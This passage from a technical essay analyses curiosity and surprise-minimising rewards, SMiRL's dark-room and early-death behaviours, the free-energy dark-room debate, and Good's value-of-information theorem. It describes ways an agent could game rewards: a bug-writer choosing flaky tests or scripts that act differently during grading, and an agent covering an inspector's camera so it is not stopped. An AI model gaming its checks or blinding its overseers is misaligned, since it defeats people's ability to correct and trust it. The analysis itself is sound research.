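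This result is derived from the reward formula, and no one observed the behavior in training. The validity checks make the strategy much harder than the formula suggests. The tests must pass on the original code and fail once the bug is in place, and some must pass again when the system undoes the changes to each file. A script that rejects good code 74% of the time would usually fail the first check, and that check alone lowers the expected reward from 0.37 to about −0.65. The test files must already exist in the original software, and the system restores them before grading, so neither role can add a random test file.

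The writer could still inflate its reward by choosing existing tests that sometimes fail for no good reason, which are common in large software projects, or by writing a script that behaves differently during checking and grading. Running the original code many times would catch most of the unreliable tests. A test that passes 26% of the time would have about a one in a million chance of passing ten runs in a row.

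The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding the writer for the solver's failures, and the experiments suggest that this would do little harm. Wei and colleagues compared their reward with one that was 1 for any valid bug and −1 otherwise, and found that feedback from the solver gave a largely negligible advantage. They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy for the writer to learn from. Removing this feedback takes away the incentive to make tests random, but also the incentive to make bugs difficult. Given only simple instructions, the writer produced trivial one-line changes. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo past improvements, worked better.

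### Sampling for variety

Part of the uncertainty that question writers are rewarded for comes from a software setting called the temperature. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and picks one at random, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. SPICE samples answers at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the solver would give the same answer all eight times and every question would earn 0.04, even though the solver's knowledge would be unchanged.

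Designers also raise the temperature to make a model try more varied searches or ideas. The title of *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* distinguishes this from curiosity. A higher temperature makes all the model's choices more varied, including those about things it already knows, regardless of how much it could learn from each option. This is like the random noise added to the controls of the car in the valley, which almost never got the car out. A model seeking information would favour the search most likely to change its beliefs, and would stop searching once it had the answer.

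Curiosity and random sampling can produce similar behavior over a short conversation, so a designer who sees many different queries can't conclude that the model is curious. One way to tell them apart is to put the answer in the context and ask the model for its next search. A curious model should move on to something it doesn't know, at any temperature. If its queries still ask about the same fact and are only slightly less varied, the variety came from the sampling.

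## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

A designer can instead reward an agent for observations it finds predictable. Such an agent loses reward when it watches a noisy TV or when it shakes a coin in a cup and looks at the result. But it can keep surprise low either by learning to control its surroundings or by going somewhere nothing happens.

### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents on a reward of this kind. The name is short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Each step of an episode has four parts:

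1. The agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state s.
2. The system calculates the reward, log p(s). The model p estimates how likely each state is, using only the states that the agent has already seen in this episode.
3. The system adds s to its record and refits p.
4. The policy chooses the next action. Its inputs are the state, the model's parameters θ and the number of steps so far.

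In Tetris, θ holds one number for each cell of the board, the share of earlier frames in which that cell contained a block. The reward is the sum over all cells of

s · log θ + (1 − s) · log(1 − θ)

where s is 1 if the cell is full and 0 if it is empty. If a cell was full in only one of the last ten frames, leaving it empty earns ln 0.9, or −0.11, and filling it earns ln 0.1, or −2.30. The agent does best when the board keeps looking the same, and since new pieces keep falling, it has to keep clearing rows.

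The policy needs θ as an input because the same board can earn different rewards at different times. A full cell lowers the reward by 2.30 if it has usually been empty but by only 0.11 if it has usually been full, and the board alone doesn't show which is the case. The policy also needs the step count, because one new frame changes an average over ten frames much more than an average over a thousand. With both added, the reward depends only on the policy's inputs, so standard learning algorithms apply. The policy can also learn to pass through unfamiliar states to reach a place that will become familiar.

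### Worlds that are unruly by themselves

Berseth and colleagues chose environments where disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. Enemies in the video game Doom throw fireballs, and a simulated humanoid slides towards a cliff or stands on a pedestal while boxes hit it. With no task reward, SMiRL agents learned near-perfect play on a small Tetris board, dodged fireballs and reduced the humanoid's falls. Agents with ICM or RND bonuses got worse at Tetris and Doom as they trained. In Tetris they built new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and in the cliff task they made the humanoid jump off.

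To explain this, Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited. A random agent in an unruly world already sees about as much variety as one that seeks novelty, and only skilled control reduces it. A random agent sees little variety in a quiet world, where an agent can avoid surprise without learning anything. They added SMiRL's change in entropy to RND's, each measured relative to a random agent. A strongly negative sum indicates an unruly world.

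| Environment | Random | RND | SMiRL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | −10.4 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 | −6.1 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 | −43.6 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 206.5 | 208.4 | 196.3 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 130.8 | 151.2 | 107.7 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 | 1.1 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 | 4.3 |
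| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 | 14.3 |

The gaps in the table are calculated from the three entropies. Three of the gaps differ from the published values, which don't match the paper's own entropies. Some entropies are negative because the estimates use probability densities. The size of a gap also depends on how many numbers describe a state, so gaps can be compared only roughly between games.

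The team expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, since most lack a clear negative gap. In Berzerk, the agent barely improved on random play, and in River Raid it saw more variety than a random agent, so it failed even at its own objective. Assault was an exception, where the agent hid on the left of the screen but was good at shooting ships.

SMiRL also needs help with exploration. In the game HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent until it reaches a safe room, and the doors along the way change position each episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With an added count bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, so it experienced more surprise early in the episode and much less later.

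These results are good evidence that avoiding surprise can teach useful skills, but the chosen environments suited the method. In each of them, losing looks very different from playing well, so rewarding familiar states is nearly the same as rewarding good play. Similarly, Berseth and colleagues expected adding SMiRL to a task reward to speed up learning when the task itself involves avoiding unpredictable events such as falls.

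### Dying early, dark rooms and covered cameras

Berseth and colleagues report in an appendix that SMiRL agents in Doom learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a similar starting state. To prevent this, the researchers had to make the agent invincible during training. In Tetris, an agent could end the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower. The researchers changed the game so that the board reset when it filled up, but the episode and the model's record continued.

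The Tetris reward gives the agent a second reason to end the game, because the reward is never above zero and an extra step can lower the total but never raise it. If the reward is −5 at every step, an agent that dies after 20 steps gets a total of −100, while one that survives all 500 steps gets −2,500. A curiosity bonus is usually positive, so it teaches agents to stay alive. The good Tetris result therefore depends on the fixed episode length as well as on the reward.

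Rhinehart and colleagues observed an agent hiding in a dark room, in this case an empty one. Their test environment also contained moving particles that the agent could freeze. When they applied SMiRL's reward to the agent's limited view, the agent often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. An agent with a full view could not have avoided surprise this way, because it would still have seen the particles.

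Staring at a wall or covering a camera follows from the same reward, but the evidence is an argument, not an experiment. For images and robots, SMiRL fits a bell curve to each feature of the state, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

reward = −Σ [ log σ + (s − μ)² / (2σ²) ]

If covering the camera makes σ ten times smaller, the reward rises by ln 10 (about 2.3) per feature, or about 46 per step with 20 features. The reward grows without limit as σ approaches zero, unless the designer sets a minimum σ. The agents in the SMiRL experiments had no action that covered a camera, so those experiments can't show whether an agent would learn to do it.

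Experiments show agents making their surroundings more predictable. In Carnival, for example, SMiRL reduced the number of moving objects. Designers usually want this behavior, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a moving object is a hazard. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate their own method with an agent that builds a fence around a goat to keep it in place. By the same logic, a warehouse robot could earn reward by blocking the other robots, though this is an inference from the reward and nobody reports testing it.

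### The dark-room dispute

Neuroscientists and philosophers had already argued about dark rooms in theories of the brain. According to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than their surprise. Critics object that an animal following this principle should find a dark corner and stay there. According to *Reinforcement learning or active inference*, a paper quoted in *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, colleagues' standard reaction is to ask whether they should just close their eyes.

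*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation, in which Thornton poses a dilemma for the principle that agents minimize surprise. If an agent can interpret its senses in any way it likes, any behavior reduces its surprise under some interpretation, and the principle is true by definition. If the agent instead measures how often each raw sensation occurs, it should block out its senses or move to the nearest dark room.

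Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. A dark room has low entropy, but it surprises a creature that expects light. Suppose an animal expects light 99% of the time. Each look into the dark carries 6.6 bits of surprise, however long the darkness lasts, compared with about 0.01 bits for each look at a lit scene. Friston adds that a dark room doesn't surprise species that have evolved to live in caves.

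The reply works only if the animal's expectation doesn't change with experience. If its 99% is based on 100 earlier looks, and it updates after every new one, the probability it assigns to darkness reaches 50% after 98 looks in the dark. After 900 looks in the dark, darkness carries only 0.15 bits of surprise. SMiRL's model also adapts, and it normally starts each episode with no expectations. Berseth and colleagues could add some by putting chosen states in the model's record at the start. When the record included a picture of a box or a checkerboard, the Tetris agent built similar patterns.

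Thornton answers Friston with four imaginary robots that film football matches, each minimising surprise in its own way. When a pink blob appears on camera, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, and another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern suits its model. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution would select the model with the lowest average surprise for its environment. Clark accepts that a dark room need not attract creatures like us, but doubts that the principle explains how we came to be such creatures.

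Sun and Firestone renewed the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that hunger would not drive a surprise-minimizing agent out of the room, because hunger is predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who could easily predict that he would "get more and more hungry, and then die". They also argue that Friston's reply is either false, because people don't really predict how long they will stay in rooms, or trivially true, because one could explain any behavior by saying that the person predicted it. They compare the second version to the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves do so because they reward themselves for it.

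A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking can either drink, which makes the prediction true, or revise the prediction. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say in *Controlled Optimism* that the choice depends on precision, the brain's confidence in a prediction. Evolution gives some optimistic predictions, such as having enough blood sugar, very high precision, so the animal acts to make them true. A hunger striker's social expectations temporarily have higher precision than the signals from the body, so they don't eat.

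Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply by imagining a room that also supplies food through a drip and keeps the body at the right temperature. Most people would still leave it. One could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, so this would bring back the desires the theory was supposed to replace. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who predicts that they will drink too much may ask friends to stop them, while an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more.

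Klein, in a comment on the exchange, argues that a theory can fit all the behavior and still be wrong about the mechanism. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the dark-room objection. A review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* repeats the reply that surprise is always relative to a model.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation of human behavior, which matters less to someone building an agent. A designer can get an agent to leave the dark room by giving it fixed expectations of being fed and active. But those expectations are in effect a task reward, and the agent leaves because of them.

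### Does expected free energy bring back the incentive to create uncertainty?

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the question of why agents avoid empty places from the question of why they explore. Fixed expectations answer the first. For the second, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, point out that an agent that plans ahead minimises expected free energy, which includes a reward for information:

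expected free energy = expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences − expected information gain

Leaving a dark room may increase prediction error at first, but what the agent learns reduces it later. In an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, Friston gave the example that the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights.

Sun and Firestone object that this leaves the time scale open, which could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also point out that people reread favourite poems and terminally ill patients take trips, with little prospect of better predictions later. The entropy limit matters more for an artificial agent. In a world that doesn't change, the information term fades as the agent learns, and eventually only the agent's preferences can keep it out of the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*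 credits expected free energy with solving the dark-room problem, but its explanation is still that humans, unlike bats, don't expect to stay in the dark.

The information term covers only the change in beliefs at the observation, so it rewards an agent for shaking the coin in the cup before looking. Whether the agent gains overall depends on its preferences. Suppose that the coin shows heads, and the agent can either lift the cup or, in a single action, shake it and then lift it. The table gives the expected free energy in bits, and lower is better:

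| Preferred chance of heads | Lift the cup | Shake, then lift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2.33 |

When observations are perfectly clear, expected free energy measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the agent's preferred distribution. An agent with no preference between heads and tails therefore tries to make both equally likely, and does best by shaking the cup that holds the coin every time. An agent that prefers heads by more than 4 to 1 leaves the coin alone when it shows heads.

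The term therefore brings back the incentive, but only for facts about which the agent has weak preferences. These include most details of the world, such as the order of a deck of cards. In the earlier example, repeatedly shuffling and reading a deck earned about 3.7 bits per step. To outweigh that, the agent would need to prefer what it could do instead by about 13 to 1 at every step. This calculation supports Wei's advice to weight the task reward heavily, but none of the letters in the dispute reports an agent that behaves this way.

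### Active inference and maximum occupancy

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares an expected-free-energy agent with a maximum occupancy agent, which earns reward for the variety of its own future actions, measured as entropy. With five available actions, the maximum occupancy agent can earn at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, per step (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It avoids death without a separate preference for survival, because a dead agent has only one action and earns no reward.

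The test was a 5 by 5 grid with two food sources in opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent with none left died. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculated each policy directly instead of training it. A setting d controlled how strictly the active inference agent chose the action with the best score:

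| Agent | Average survival, in steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference, d = 0.5 | 539 | Usually visited both sources |
| Active inference, d = 10 | 4,883 | Spent 99.8% of its time at one source |

At d = 0.8, the active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent, but it travelled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that maximum occupancy combines exploration and survival, while active inference gives up one for the other.

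The stationary agent stayed at the food source because it had the most to learn there, so it had not found a dark room. Food that is present has an 80% chance of still being there at the next step, so an agent that stays gains about 0.72 bits at each step. An agent that leaves for one step and comes back gains only about 0.90 bits over the two steps. Because the food changed by itself, the agent could keep collecting information without creating uncertainty. In a second version of the grid, the agent's visits were meant to use up the food, but the published settings give food the same 20% chance of disappearing whether or not the agent is there, so it is unclear whether the agent could influence the food at all.

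The penalty for death mattered as much as the principle behind the agent. When there was no penalty and d was below about 2.5, the active inference agent earned a better score by starving, much like the SMiRL agents that died early in Doom. The agent's specified preference against death implies a penalty of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 in the main comparison because the higher penalty made the agent nearly deterministic. At large d, the choice of penalty made almost no difference.

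The results come from one very small grid, and measuring how widely an agent roams favours maximum occupancy, which rewards variety. Maximum occupancy could also be vulnerable to noise, because its general formula includes a weight β on the unpredictability of the next state. The experiments set β to zero, but with a positive β, an agent could earn reward from a random display.

### Combining the two drives

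Adding a reward for surprise to a reward for avoiding it doesn't work because, as *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the sum still rewards only one or the other. With weights of 0.7 for seeking surprise and 0.3 for avoiding it, the agent behaves as if it had a weight of 0.4 for seeking it. The paper instead trains a mixture of policies in one network, some maximising surprise and others minimising it. Berseth and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring surprise over different periods. Their novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen in training, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode. This combination helped the humanoid walk on a treadmill, but it didn't help on the cliff or the pedestal, where SMiRL already did well alone.

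Rhinehart and colleagues reward certainty about the hidden state of the world instead of quiet observations. Their agent, IC2, minimises the entropy of its beliefs averaged over the whole episode. Suppose that two particles can each be in any of 16 places, and, to keep the example simple, that the agent can watch both at once. The entropies of its observations and beliefs, in bits, would be:

| Behaviour | Observations | Beliefs at each moment | Beliefs averaged over the episode |
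|---|---|---|---|
| Hide in the empty room | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Watch the moving particles | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Stop the particles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises the entropy of its observations can hide from the particles, and one that minimises uncertainty at each moment can watch them. Only the reward in the last column gives the agent a reason to stop the particles, and IC2 stopped them. This reward gives the agent no reason to shake a cup, since shaking adds to the entropy. But an agent that doesn't know the particles exist has nothing to be uncertain about and could stay in the empty room. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to explore, with a bonus for information about how the world works.

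*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques et al., 2021) describes two policies that take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy is rewarded with log p(o) for each observation o, much like SMiRL. The Explore policy is rewarded for the surprise that Control experiences during its next turn, so it gains little from a noisy television that Control can walk away from. The system counts only the surprise in the second half of Control's turn, which gives Control time to recover.

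By contrast, they calculate that an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations spends time in each state in proportion to eʰ, where h is the entropy of what it sees there. A television showing one of 30 channels at random would get 30 times as much of the agent's time as a state where the observation never changes. If the screen shows 100 random black or white pixels instead, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰.

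Fickinger and colleagues prove that their game leads the agent to cover the environment's underlying states, under assumptions about how common quiet states are. They also report better exploration than RND and SMiRL. But Explore has a reason to cause uncertainty that Control can't undo. If Explore locks the agent in a room with the television and Control can't open the door during its 20 steps, Explore earns about 49 bits from the last ten steps alone. Control has the opposite incentive, and in the team's illustration it learns to lock the door of a room full of randomly moving objects so that Explore can't enter.

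A simpler option is to switch between the two rewards. A designer could measure how far each one moves entropy from that of a random agent, then train on the one with the larger effect. By the figures above, this rule would choose to avoid surprise in Tetris, where SMiRL lowers entropy by 11.9 and RND raises it by 1.5, and to seek surprise in Berzerk. But an agent can easily raise entropy by changing channels on a television, or lower it by staying in an empty room in an otherwise busy world. The rule would choose to seek surprise in the first case and avoid it in the second, even though the agent had learned no useful skill in either.

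## Which tricks would pay an agent that values information for its uses

Curiosity rewards and rewards for avoiding surprise depend on an agent's observations or beliefs, not on what the agent can do with them. An agent could instead judge an observation by its value of information, which is how much being able to act on the observation raises expected task reward. Decision theorists and statisticians have studied this quantity for about a century, and their results show whether most of the tricks would benefit such an agent.

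### Free evidence never lowers expected reward

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. Utility here is a number for how good an outcome is, such as the total task reward.

Let the Hᵢ be the possible states of the world, and let u(A, Hᵢ) be the utility of act A in state Hᵢ. For each act A and each possible result E of the observation, define

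f(A, E) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ) · u(A, Hᵢ)

This is the part of act A's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is E. An agent that chooses now picks one act for all results, while an agent that looks first picks the best act for each result:

choose now: max over A of [ Σ f(A, E), summed over E ]

look first: Σ [ max over A of f(A, E) ], summed over E

Let A* be the act that is best if the agent doesn't look. For every result E, the largest f(A, E) is at least f(A*, E), and summing over the results proves the theorem. The two totals are equal exactly when A* is still a best act after every result that can occur, so an observation that could never change the agent's choice is worth nothing to it.

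Suppose a prize of 10 is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right, and the agent can open only one. If a free peek shows where the prize is, f(left, "left") = ½ × 10 = 5 and f(left, "right") = 0, and these values are swapped for the right door. Opening either door without looking is worth 5 + 0 = 5, and looking first is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so the peek is worth 5.

Good's three-page note answered a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on everything known about a horse to one based only on its jockey. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the answer back through Savage's 1954 textbook and a 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Good added that consulting one's own records is also an observation. An agent that deletes its notes therefore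 gives up free evidence.

The theorem holds even when the observation makes nothing certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, requires only that the agent's present probability for anything equal the probability it expects, on average, to hold after the observation.

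### Degraded information is never better

A signal is a degraded copy of another if someone could produce it from the original and random numbers, without observing the world again. Suppose a smeared peephole shows the wrong door 20% of the time. An agent with a clean peephole could produce the same kind of signal by randomly switching the answer one time in five. It could therefore achieve anything with the clean view that it could achieve with the smeared one.

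The statistician David Blackwell proved the harder converse in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had called one experiment more informative than another if it does at least as well in every decision problem. Blackwell showed that this happens only when the worse experiment is a degraded copy of the better one. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removes an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

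Most pairs of signals are not related in this way, and the number of bits in each is a poor guide to its value. The smeared peephole raises the average value of opening a door from 5 to 8, so it is worth 3 before any cost. That is 60% of the clean peephole's value, with only 28% of its information. A signal about which door to open can also be worth nothing. If the agent already gives the left door a probability of 0.9, a clue that moves this to either 0.99 or 0.6 carries 0.18 bits on average, but the agent opens the left door in both cases.

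According to *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), two tests can have equal information gain while only one changes which goals an agent can achieve. Information gain ranks signals correctly when one is a degraded copy of the other. Viteri and colleagues prove a version of this for whole policies. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, a policy that yields strictly better evidence than another has higher total undiscounted information gain. The conflict between information gain and usefulness therefore comes from comparing signals about different things, such as a sign on a door and a serial number on its frame.

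### The value of information in an unknown environment

Good's agent makes one observation and one choice. A learning agent makes many of both, and what it learns now may help only much later. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information for this case as

value of information = V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

Here V*(s, h) is the expected return from state s for an agent that explores and acts as well as possible given its history h, and h₀ is the history at the start. Hours of watching a random television add to h but don't help the agent earn more, so the information gained has zero value. Searching an empty part of a maze gives information with positive value because the agent then has less left to search.

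Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10% chance that a neighbouring bush is better, and crawling there gives a reward of −5. Suppose that crawling back also gives −5 and that a bad bush gives nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, trying the bush is worthwhile if a good bush gives at least 28 per step. With γ = 0.95, a good bush must give about 55, because the caterpillar discounts the later benefits of what it learns more heavily. An information-gain bonus for tasting the bush would be 0.47 bits in both cases, regardless of how much a good bush gives.

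The defined value can be negative for a single unlucky history. If a good bush gives 30 per step and γ = 0.99, a caterpillar on the bush gains about 852 by learning that it is good and loses about 74 by learning that it is bad. The average is about +19, in line with Good's theorem. A designer who rewarded the agent with the defined value after each discovery would therefore punish it for bad news, as a signed entropy reward can.

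### Two doors and a price for looking

Now suppose every look costs 1, whether the agent looks at the doors, a random television with 30 channels, or a 20-digit serial number on the door frame. Once the agent knows where the prize is, it can also have someone move the prize at random, for free, and then look at the doors again.

| Action | Surprise, in bits | Information gain, in bits | Worth before cost | Worth after cost |
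|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peek at the doors | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Watch the television | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Read the serial number | 66 | 66 | 0 | −1 |
| Have the prize moved, then peek again | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

An agent that peeks once and opens the door earns 9. If it instead has the prize moved and peeks again, ten times over, before opening the door, it earns −1, while an agent rewarded for information gain collects 11 bits by doing the same. An agent rewarded only for the prize would never have it moved.

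If the designer adds an information bonus to the task reward with weight η, each extra round of moving and peeking is worth η − 1, so the agent keeps going forever if η is above 1. Reading the serial number is worth 66η − 1, which is positive at any weight above about 0.015. A weight of 0.5 would stop the extra rounds, but the agent would still read every serial number in the building before opening a door.

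An agent can also gain from having the prize moved because the prize may end up behind a door that costs less to open. Suppose the agent knows that the prize, worth 10, is behind a locked door that costs 6 to open, and the other door is free. Taking the prize where it is earns 4, while having it moved and peeking again earns ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 − 1 = 6. The gain comes from the move, not from the ignorance it causes, since an agent that could watch the move for free would earn 7. In any trick that involves uncertainty, an agent that would do at least as well by watching what happens has no use for its own ignorance.

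### A verdict on each trick

The table applies these results to an agent that has a sound model, calculates correctly and pays something for each step.

| Trick | Worth to the agent | When a similar action would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Watching or triggering noise | Zero, less the time spent | The "noise" contains a clue to a choice the agent faces |
| Causing chaos, such as toppling blocks | Zero, less the time and the damage | The agent will later have to predict or stop such falls |
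| Learning useless detail | Zero, less the time and memory | Some later task may depend on the detail |
| Hiding a fact and rediscovering it | Zero at best, and −1 per round with the doors | Changing the fact improves the agent's prospects |
| Forgetting and relearning | Zero at best, less the cost of relearning | The forgotten knowledge was taking up scarce memory |
| Spoiling its own sensor | Zero at best, and −2 for the smeared peephole | The sensor costs more to run than it is worth |

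The verdict on useless detail is the least settled, because it depends on which tasks the agent expects. If there is a one in a thousand chance that someone will later pay 10 for the serial number, knowing it is worth 0.01. An agent that knew nothing about its future tasks might have to treat almost any learnable fact as possibly useful, and it would then behave much like an agent rewarded for information gain. This is also the best argument for training on curiosity alone when the designers don't yet know the task. It doesn't justify watching noise, because knowing past random frames helps only with future tasks about those frames.

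### Tests that destroy and experiments that randomise

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without the assumptions behind the proof. Skyrms sets out the most important assumptions, which are that the observation doesn't change the state of the world or the acts available afterwards, and that the agent is sure it will update correctly and then choose the best act.

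A destructive test violates the first assumption. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs it, he is sure it is dry because he has already lit it. If the match is worth 10 when it lights and has a 90% chance of being dry, using it untested is worth 9 and testing it first is worth 0.

Destroying something can still be worthwhile if the agent learns about other things of the same kind. Suppose a box of 100 matches is worth 100 if they are all dry and nothing if they are all damp, with equal chances, and the alternative is a lighter worth 60. Without a test, the agent takes the lighter. If it burns one match first, it can then choose the better option, so it expects ½ × 99 + ½ × 60 = 79.5. The theorem accounts for this once the value of the lost match is subtracted. Information gain doesn't include that loss, so an agent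 rewarded only for information gain would burn a single match as readily as one of a hundred.

Researchers create randomness to measure a drug's effect when they assign patients by coin flip, which seems to contradict the conclusion about noise. Suppose the drug does nothing, and half the patients have mild cases and half have severe ones, with recovery rates of 80% and 20%. If doctors give the drug only to mild cases, it appears to raise recovery from 20% to 80%. If they assign it by coin flip, about 50% of patients recover with or without it.

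A coin flip is useful in a medical trial because it makes the treatment each patient gets independent of their illness, and researchers can record every flip without spoiling the experiment. An agent with a complete model wouldn't need the coin, because the value of a random assignment is the average value of the assignments the coin might produce. At least one of those assignments is as good as the average, so the agent could choose it directly. Researchers randomise because they don't trust their models to include every relevant difference between patients. A real agent has good reason to do the same, but that doesn't justify valuing the flips for being unpredictable.

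### Uncertainty in others

An agent can gain by making someone else uncertain. Suppose it hides a prize behind one of two doors and an opponent opens one. If the opponent knows that the agent chooses the left door 70% of the time, he opens that door and finds the prize 70% of the time. Choosing the door with a fair coin lowers this to 50%, the best the agent can do. The opponent's chance stays at 50% even if the agent sees the coin and remembers where it put the prize. The agent's own ignorance would help only if the opponent could read its memory or notes.

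Bargaining gives the most convincing cases of harmful knowledge. Suppose a painting is genuine or fake with equal probability. A genuine one is worth 100 to the buyer and 80 to the seller, and a fake is worth nothing to either. If neither can tell, the buyer values the painting at 50 and the seller at 40, so both gain 5 by trading at 45. What the seller gets depends on what he learns and on whether the buyer knows about it:

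| What the seller does | What happens | Seller's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | Sells at 45 | 45 |
| Looks in secret | Sells a fake at 45, keeps a genuine painting | 62.5 |
| Looks, and the buyer knows it | The buyer suspects a fake and refuses | 40 |

The free look costs the seller 5 in the last row, where he can't prove what he saw. If the look stays secret, it is worth 17.5, as we would expect from Good's theorem, because the buyer's behaviour doesn't change. The harm comes from the buyer's response, and the theorem assumes that nobody responds. The seller would benefit from making sure that he can't look and that the buyer knows this.

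Predictors cause a related problem. In Newcomb's problem, someone can take an opaque box alone or with a visible $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. Skyrms considers an offer to peek into the opaque box before choosing, assuming the predictions are just as accurate for people who peek. Someone who peeks will take both boxes whatever they see.

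An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act by what it is evidence for, would refuse the peek. If predictions are right 90% of the time, taking one box without peeking has an expected value of $900,000 by this standard, compared with $101,000 after a peek. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist counts only what an act brings about and takes both boxes either way, so the peek can't change the choice and is worth nothing.

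Valuing information for its uses therefore keeps an agent from blinding itself, but not from blinding other people. If an inspector would stop the agent after seeing what it does, the agent gains by covering the inspector's camera. The calculation is the same as for the hidden prize, and no bonus for the agent's own knowledge would remove the incentive.

### Limited memory and imprecise probabilities

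Good's theorem assumes that neither collecting nor keeping information reduces the agent's reward. Suppose relearning a fact reduces reward by 1, and holding it in memory reduces reward by 0.1 per step because it displaces something else. If the agent next needs the fact in 50 steps, keeping it loses 5, so the agent does better to forget it, use the memory for something else, and look again later. If it needs the fact in fewer than ten steps, it should keep it. A bonus of 0.9 for relearning would distort this choice by lowering the break-even point from ten steps to one.

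A stranger exception involves agents with imprecise probabilities. They can't settle on a single probability, so they use a range and judge each act by its worst case within that range. Suppose a fair coin decided whether a prize is behind the left or the right door, and the agent can take either a ticket that pays 10 if the prize is on the left or a sure payment of 4. The ticket is worth 5 on average, so the agent takes it.

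Now a stranger writes "left" or "right" on a card without knowing where the prize is. The chance q that he writes "left" could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent learns for free whether the card names the prize door. By Bayes' rule, the left door then has probability q if it does and 1 − q if it doesn't. Either could be anything from 0 to 1, so the ticket's worst case is now 0. The agent therefore takes the 4, which leaves it 1 worse off than it would have been without the information.

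The agent would avoid this loss if it could commit in advance to taking the ticket whatever it heard. Li and Zhou (2015) prove that Blackwell's result holds for a wide class of uncertainty-averse agents that can commit to a plan. For agents that can't, they extend it only under certain conditions. The imprecise agent is therefore one of the few that might reasonably pay to stay ignorant, although it would gain nothing from ignorance that it couldn't gain by committing to a plan.

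### Wrong models, short-sighted planning and rewards that can be gamed

The theorem concerns what the agent expects to gain by its own probabilities, which may differ from what it actually gains. Torsell's account of Hosiasson's article describes two arguments that differ on this point. One assumes that a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and concludes that a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much. The other drops that assumption and concludes only that the better-informed bettor expects to win at least as much.

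Suppose the agent trusts a peephole that shows the wrong door 70% of the time. It expects to earn 9 by peeking but earns 2 on average, less than the 5 it would average by opening a door at random. In a more extreme example from Skyrms, a prisoner believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him draw the opposite conclusion from any evidence. He therefore has good reason to refuse evidence. An agent that knows its network learns badly from certain data has a similar but weaker reason to avoid that data.

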